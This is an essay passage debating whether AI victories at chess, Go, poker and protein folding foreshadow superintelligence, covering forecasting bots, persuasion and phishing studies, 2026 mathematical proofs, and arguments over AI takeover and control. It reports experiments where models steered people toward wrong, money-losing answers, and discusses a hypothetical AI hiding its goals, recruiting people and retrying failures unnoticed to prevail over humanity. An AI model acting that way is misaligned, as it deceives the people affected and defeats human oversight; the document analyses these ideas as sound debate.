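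ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current market price, which they can copy. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether anyone had improved on the price by August. Of the forecasters with enough results to test, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it by more than chance could explain, given the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The tie between people and machines on these questions may therefore partly reflect how closely both followed the market.

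Forecasters may be able to do better than the market price, though. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on US interest-rate decisions, and it cites a Financial Times comparison in which an AI system only matched the market. These decisions normally come eight times a year, so the sample is small.

Open tournaments also suggest that the best human forecasters and the best bots are close in skill. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first place and five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup on August 20, while the tournament was still running. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

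Speed seems to matter more in forecasting than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander writes that a startup founder said his program had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander thinks such programs profit partly because they can research and bet on hundreds of markets a week, more than a person has time for. If so, a machine can gain a large advantage without better judgment than the best people.

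### How much better could a forecaster get?

If forecasting bots level off near the best people, that will support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Alexander expects the bots to be well beyond the best people by mid-2027 if they keep improving at the recent rate. He gives about 70% odds that AI will far surpass the best people, and tries to estimate by how much in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*

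The case for a plateau comes from a 2010 study, co-authored by Daniel Reeves, in which betting markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for box-office takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep matches even, which makes them unpredictable. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professionals improve on a simple baseline by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the markets' improvement in sports.

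Alexander then makes three rough guesses at how well the best possible forecaster could do. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, he estimates that this forecaster would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. He bases the highest figure on how large a handicap chess engines can give grandmasters. This is shaky, because the value of a handicap varies even within chess, and nothing connects it to how predictable elections are.

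An improvement of 4 to 12 percentage points would be valuable to a trader or a government but would not let anyone foresee most surprises. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction gives no number for a "meaningful" advantage, so if AI ends up in this range, each side could claim to have been right.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Most experiments have tested the easier task of changing people's opinions. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When the model had basic information about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterward were 81% higher than in debates between two people. The human debaters had no special training. AI has since out-persuaded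 professional canvassers and champion debaters too, but winning an argument is different from getting someone to do something that harms them.

An experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to the prediction. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them toward right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded about eight percentage points more often than human persuaders, who could earn a bonus for success but were not trained. It also did better than the humans at steering people to wrong answers, which lost them money. But these people had been misled about the facts and did not knowingly choose to lose money.

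Phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a dangerous link, also work against the victim's interest. In a 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked on links in emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. The rate was also 54% for emails written by human experts, and 12% for generic phishing emails. The study had only about 100 participants and used models far behind today's.

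No published experiment seems to combine trained persuaders, teams and an act that requires a serious sacrifice from the person persuaded. Researchers could not ethically run one with high stakes, so this prediction will probably remain harder to test than the one about forecasting.

### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with the company's language model Claude posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the result extends to a broader version, the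 generalized Riemann hypothesis. On the same day, mathematicians announced a separate proof of the broader version, found without AI.

These results support the defenders of superintelligence more than the skeptics. Claude is a general-purpose model, unlike AlphaZero or AlphaFold. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so a lack of time, in the ordinary sense, does not explain why they had not settled it. People also had not generally thought of such research as a game. It has no opponent, and it is often hard to tell from a half-finished proof whether it will work.

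They are also relevant to a doubt Newman raises in *Lab vs. Life*. He writes that even if AI could supply millions of thinkers of Nobel Prize caliber, the scientists we already have may be enough to find most of the ideas that are ready to be found. Mathematics evidently had important ideas that were ready but that people had missed. The separate proof shows that people could find at least one of them unaided, though only after a very long search.

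Skeptics can answer that a proof, like a game, has a definite result that others can check. An AI can easily make thousands of failed attempts and keep the one that works. Proving a theorem also requires no new facts from the outside world, so mathematics probably belongs with chess in Narayanan's scheme, as a task limited by computation. On that view, a machine that proves theorems could still be no better than people at predicting a war, and it would still have to wait to see how patients respond to a new drug.

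But this means that many more tasks are like chess than it first appeared. They include some of the most admired intellectual work, and probably much of programming and chip design, where tests and simulations can catch many mistakes with little effort. Managing a hospital or negotiating a peace treaty is still not like chess, because nobody can try thousands of versions and keep the best.

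## What can skeptics and defenders each fairly conclude about superintelligence?

Defenders can fairly conclude that the best human performance is not a natural limit, and that a machine can defeat people without surpassing them at everything. Skeptics can reply that winning a game has never given a machine any power outside that game. These conclusions do not show what would happen if one machine surpassed people at most tasks.

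### Three steps and three meanings

To get from game-playing programs to an AI that nobody can stop, an argument has to take three steps:

1. Machines exceed people at chess, Go and protein structure prediction.
2. So machines will exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks.
3. Whatever exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks gets its way in the world.

Skeptics who charge defenders with equivocation mean that "superhuman" changes its meaning along the way.

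| Step | What "superhuman" means | What has to be true for the step to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better than the best people at one stated task | Match results or measurements |
| 2 | Better than the best people at nearly every task | The tasks that machines have mastered are a fair sample of the rest, and one system can combine the skills |
| 3 | Able to prevail over people who resist | The AI wants something people oppose, and they can't make up for its skill with numbers, resources or AI of their own |

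Step 2 is also ambiguous. It could mean that for each task there is some machine that beats people, or that a single machine beats people at every task. A thousand programs like Stockfish and AlphaFold would make the first reading true, but none of them would be a superintelligence.

The best-known defenders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), don't rest step 2 on chess. Their book defines superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", according to the review *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies another semi outsider*, and argues that everyone will die if anybody builds one with anything like current methods. MIRI also says that pursuing a goal is not enough to make a machine superintelligent, "or Stockfish would be a superintelligence". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses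 the book of unexamined premises and a linguistic sleight of hand, but Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "superhuman" fairly carefully. The charge of equivocation is fairer against people who recite a list of beaten champions as if it proved what comes next.

For step 3, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, compare a war against superintelligence to a chess game between a modern engine and the world's best players, a contest that is neither close nor interesting. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, counts whether a hostile AI would succeed among the questions the book leaves open.

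An AI might not need to be superhuman at nearly everything to succeed. The post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes an imaginary AI that beats people at everything except ARC-AGI 2, a set of visual puzzles, and suggests that it could still take over the world. The third step is easier in one way if an AI can have such gaps, but this also means that the number of tasks a machine has mastered is a poor measure of the danger. A machine could be superhuman at 95% of tasks and still be harmless because it can't do the few that matter in a conflict.

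### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky explained the reasoning behind the chess comparison years earlier, in Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*. He can't predict the next move of either Kasparov or a weaker grandmaster, and he would guess the same move for both, the best one he can see. But his belief that Kasparov is the better player is still a prediction about the result of a game. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but confidently expects to arrive.

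This is correct, and it answers people who refuse to worry until someone describes exactly how an AI would defeat us. But in the essay, the passenger also has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan well enough to get there, and knows the city. Yudkowsky likewise says he knows Kasparov's goal "within the confines of the chess board". Nobody would predict from Kasparov's chess rating that he could win an election, and he was in fact much less successful in politics than in chess.

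The prediction carries over to a superintelligence only if its goals conflict with ours. The rules of chess guarantee conflict, since only one side can win, but elsewhere both sides can often gain, for instance by trading. MIRI's introduction to the subject, *The Problem* (2025), argues that most of the goals an AI could have would be very bad for us, even though we can't predict which one it would have. It compares treating good and bad outcomes as equally likely to putting the odds of winning the lottery at 50% because there are only two possible results. Those who expect conflict usually argue that we might interfere with almost any plan, and that we use land, energy and materials that the AI could use instead.

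Developers do not pick a goal at random from all possible ones, though, so we need to know which goals training tends to produce. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that training on short tasks will not reliably produce a long-term goal unless the goal helps with those tasks. Their example is a language model trained to predict the next word. To get the best total score over a long text of its own, the model could write "blah" repeatedly, accepting a few bad scores at the start because every later "blah" would be easy to predict. GPT-3 did not learn to do this, because its training scored each prediction separately, on text that people had written. The example is less reassuring about newer models trained on long tasks, where the reward depends on many actions together.

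The two sides in chess also start with equal forces, whereas an AI would have fewer resources than humanity, at least at first. *That Alien Message The Animation* includes a reader's objection to a Yudkowsky story in which people outwit much slower beings who are simulating them. The reader says that the people in the story can draw on a universe's worth of computation and physical experiments, but a real AI has only what we give it. It would have more than we do only after it had taken over part of the world, and how it could do that is a large part of what the story needs to explain. A person with a big enough head start can beat a chess engine. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal reports crushing one with an extra queen but losing about 20 games in a row with only an extra rook. Nobody knows whether humanity's head start is more like the queen or the rook. We may also give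 it away, because an AI with more money, computers and access is more useful to its owner.

A chess engine can only move its pieces, in full view of an opponent who knows the game has started. An AI in the real world could hide its goals and recruit people to help, so intelligence might be a bigger advantage there than in chess. In a discussion of titotal's experiment, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, one reader argues that chess is only a little richer than noughts and crosses, and that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive in the "general Game of Life". Another replies that people act under great uncertainty in real life, which makes any such argument difficult.

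The poker results give some support to both skeptics and defenders. Libratus won decisively over 120,000 hands, but it could easily have been behind after 1,000. An AI that made thousands of small investments would also profit from a small edge. One that needed 20 things in a row to go right, with a 95% chance of each, would succeed only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Its chances would improve a lot if it could fail unnoticed and try again.

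### Would a superintelligence look like magic?

One skeptical argument from 2023 is that AlphaZero, taken as a preview of superintelligence, is surprisingly familiar. It ended up playing openings that people had played for centuries. When researchers examined its network, they found many human concepts, such as the balance of material. Experts can usually explain why one of its moves is a good candidate, even if they can't say why it is better than another. The main lessons for human players were modest. They push the pawn on the edge of the board a little more often and worry less about giving up a pawn to restrict the opponent's pieces.

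On this view, a superintelligent adviser to a paperclip company would do what a management consultant does, only better. It would recommend good equipment, cheap metal, large factories and well-placed warehouses. If we asked it to design a fusion power plant, it would still have to run imperfect simulations, do experiments and improve the design step by step.

Defenders can accept most of the skeptics' argument, because I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine need not do anything we would call magic. A player can lose a game and understand every move afterwards. Similarly, a company could put its rivals out of business by making slightly better decisions about equipment, metal and warehouses, without using any idea they couldn't understand. The skeptics' argument is useful against predictions that a superintelligence could ignore physics or skip experiments, but it gives little reason to think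 we could resist one.

Chess may also be a misleading example. One reply to the argument compares it with tic-tac-toe and Go. A perfect machine at tic-tac-toe plays as we would expect, and any careful person can draw with it. AlphaZero plays chess mostly as people do, but better. In Go, which allows far more strategies, machines found more ones that people had missed. If this pattern extends to science or politics, where there is much more to discover, a superintelligence should surprise us more than AlphaZero did.

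The history of Go supports this reply to some extent, since AlphaGo Zero came to choose corner sequences that no professional had known. But professionals could learn from the machines, so the new ideas were not beyond human understanding. Three games are also too few to establish a trend, especially since they were chosen to illustrate it.

Barak and Edelman give a more general reason to expect that we could follow a superintelligence's reasoning, which is that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. It took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. But Barak and Edelman also describe a chess move that has no short explanation. An engine may sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every possible sequence of replies, and the only full justification is the enormous tree of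 those moves. We can't tell in advance how many good real-world plans would also have no short explanation.

### Intelligence and power

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate goes wrong when it ranks animals, people and a future AI on a single scale of intelligence. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Compared with people before technology, they write, we are already "superintelligent".

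Narayanan and Kapoor divide the fear of losing control into two steps. Increasing capability leads to increasing power, and power leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to prevent it from leading to more power. People who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent this, and try to make powerful AI safe instead. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest borrowing methods from engineering and computer security, such as audits, automatic shutdowns, and giving each program access only to what it needs for its job.

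Deep Blue is an extreme case of capability without power. Its only output was a chess move, so getting better at chess could not have let it affect anything else. An argument that goes straight from step 1 to step 3 therefore fails, because it ignores the difference between capability and power.

It is less effective against step 3 itself. Technology made people powerful, but chimpanzees have the same metals in the ground and almost no technology, so developing it must require some kind of intelligence. Barak and Edelman suspect that our ability to pass on knowledge matters more than the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain. They say Newton got further than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more people's work. If they are right, an AI that has read most of what people have written and can share what it learns with thousands of copies of itself could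 have the same advantage.

People may also hand over power voluntarily. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points to an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. Those executives would formally keep their power, but it would be hard to say what they still controlled, as with a centaur player who always accepts the engine's move. They could switch the system off, but their company might then quickly lose to competitors that kept theirs on.

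Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to prevent the worst of this, because badly controlled AI will make too many expensive mistakes. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they stress that a long causal chain separates an increase in capability from its effects on society. This is a good reason to expect delay, and AlphaFold's benefits have indeed been slow to reach medicine. But the delay gives people time to act only if they can see what is happening along the way.

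### People will have engines too

When Kasparov played Deep Blue, he was not allowed to use a chess engine. Barak and Edelman point out that nobody would enforce such a rule in a struggle over the future. People would use every tool they had, including AI that writes code, secures computer systems and monitors other AIs. The relevant contest is therefore between an AI with its own long-term plans and people equipped with AI that has only short-term goals.

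Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if we can judge the result on its own merits. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing a program to a specification all count. A plan to increase a company's value over the next decade is long-term, because nobody can be confident it is good before carrying it out. They accept that AI will far surpass people at many short-term tasks, and that someone may build an AI with long-term goals. But they argue that for people to lose control, that AI would also have to be far better at long-term strategy than people using AI with short-term goals.

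They doubt that a company made up entirely of AI would have a large advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. The further ahead we look, the less the future depends on anything we can measure now, so a brilliant forecaster eventually does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Weather models, for example, beat simple rules for days or weeks but not for much longer.

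As evidence that strategy rewards cognitive skill less than technical work does, they cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
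| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. The data on Swedish men can't test that, because the scale runs from 1 to 9 with an average of about 5, so even a perfect score is only two standard deviations above average. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, which suggests that cognitive skill helps, or at least that the people who appoint them think so. Differences among Swedish men are also a poor guide to what something much further from the average could do.

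Readers of their post raise two more objections. One is that an AI needs to find only a single long-term strategy that people can't match, while Barak and Edelman have to rule out every such strategy. The other is that scientists may not work on short-term goals at all. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof.

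A more basic reply is that a good strategist may not need to see far ahead if it can react quickly. A reader's comment on Understanding AI uses the example of a fusion reactor. The hot gas inside is so chaotic that it would escape within milliseconds, but fast control systems that are not especially clever hold it in place with small corrections. An AI chief executive could similarly run a company well by noticing problems within minutes and correcting them, without a brilliant ten-year plan. Sotala also concludes, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, that the limits on prediction are real but leave AI plenty of room to improve on people.

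Barak and Edelman add that long-term skill is hard to train. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system will complete 100 actions 37% of the time but 1,000 actions only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it will have few successes to learn from. AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can return a company to an earlier state. This was a serious obstacle when they wrote, in the days of GPT-3, but developers can reduce it by rewarding partial progress or by starting with a model that already makes few mistakes.

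The skeptics' point that other people will have AI too has held up better. According to a passage quoted by an Astral Codex Ten reader, the founder whose forecasting program made a fortune on Kalshi has apparently run out of easy money there, and rivals with similar programs are competing for what is left. An advantage over unaided people matters much less once they have the same tools. But having our own AI protects us only as long as it does what we ask and is nearly as good as the AI we're worried about.

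### Minds that don't fit on a scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", one that can be superhuman at one task and worse than a child at another, and can combine brilliant insight with errors that few people would make. They reject the idea that intelligence is a quantity and that the only question is how much of it a machine could have, though both skeptics and defenders often talk this way. KataGo, for example, plays Go at a superhuman level but can misjudge a ring of stones.

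They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and argue that there is no principled way to reduce it to a single number. Suppose an AI scores 90 at mathematics and 30 at negotiation, while a person scores 50 and 60. The AI has the higher average, 60 to 55, if both tasks count equally, but the person leads 57.5 to 45 if negotiation counts three times as much as mathematics.

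The ranking depends on someone's choice of weights. But an AI that scored 90 and 70 would rank above this person whatever the weights, so the argument doesn't rule out superintelligence in the sense of being better at nearly everything. It shows only that one impressive result isn't enough to place a machine on a scale.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that excellent performance at one kind of task is no reason to assume broad ability, and that a silly mistake doesn't prove a system lacks it. A skeptic who finds an absurd error in a leading model's output has therefore learned about that error, and perhaps about how far to trust the model, but not much about what else it can do.

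Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* warns against taking this too far. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, believes that good players all have different strengths, so none is better than another. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master rated 2400 and loses badly. Those odds would require a rating of about 2330. He then proposes that they team up to cover each other's weaknesses. The master replies that in "the smaller universe of chess" one player can simply be better, though Humman could surely teach him something about other subjects.

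That reply doesn't settle whether the wider world is enough like chess for one mind to be simply better than ours. Even in games, players can't always be ranked from weakest to strongest. Amateurs could beat a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, agree that machines will far surpass people but think developers should stop aiming for generality. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. AlphaFold is their model of success, and they doubt that one system asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match a specialist at either. Hassabis and Elon Musk object that human brains are general, since they could in principle learn anything computable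 with enough time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that we feel general because we don't notice what we can't do.

The system they propose, which could quickly learn to beat people at any task, would raise most of the same worries as superintelligence, though it sounds more modest. A collection of separate specialists might be safer because no single one could plan across all their fields, but that would depend heavily on what coordinated them. Developers may not build specialists anyway, since general-purpose models now do some of the work that once seemed to need them, including proving famous theorems.

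### Which cases count as evidence?

Researchers chose chess and Go largely because they looked tractable, with exact rules and clear results. If 100 of 1,000 important tasks had these advantages and machines mastered 95 of those 100, we could infer little about the other 900 from that 95% success rate. Defenders who say that machines win wherever people seriously try also tend to leave out Diplomacy, where Meta tried seriously but no program has clearly surpassed the best players.

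People can also choose examples selectively when arguing about the speed of progress. *The Problem* claims that AI commonly goes far beyond people soon after it can do a task at all. A reader objected that this is false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, and true of Go only if "doing Go at all" means beating a top professional. Someone replying in MIRI's defense conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". Chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to the top.

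Skeptics select too. They like to cite chess, where the machines' victory changed little outside the game, and say less about protein structures, where a program transformed a field within a few years. They also note that Deep Blue never learned to do anything else. But nobody built it to. A standard rule for weighing evidence makes the problem clear:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

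Deep Blue is weak evidence about whether general superintelligence is possible. It would have been useless at everything but chess either way, so its narrowness doesn't change the odds. Its victory changes them only slightly. Someone who thought general superintelligence was impossible might still have given a fast calculator a 90% chance of eventually winning at chess, compared with 100% if it was possible. The ratio of 100% to 90% is about 1.1, which raises a probability of 50% to about 53%.

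Results from general-purpose systems can be much stronger evidence, for or against superintelligence. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that significant generalization from games to more open-ended tasks would be "very much a point against" his view that AI progress has strict speed limits. By the same standard, defenders should count it against their view if general-purpose models keep improving at tasks with clear scores but stay mediocre at other tasks.
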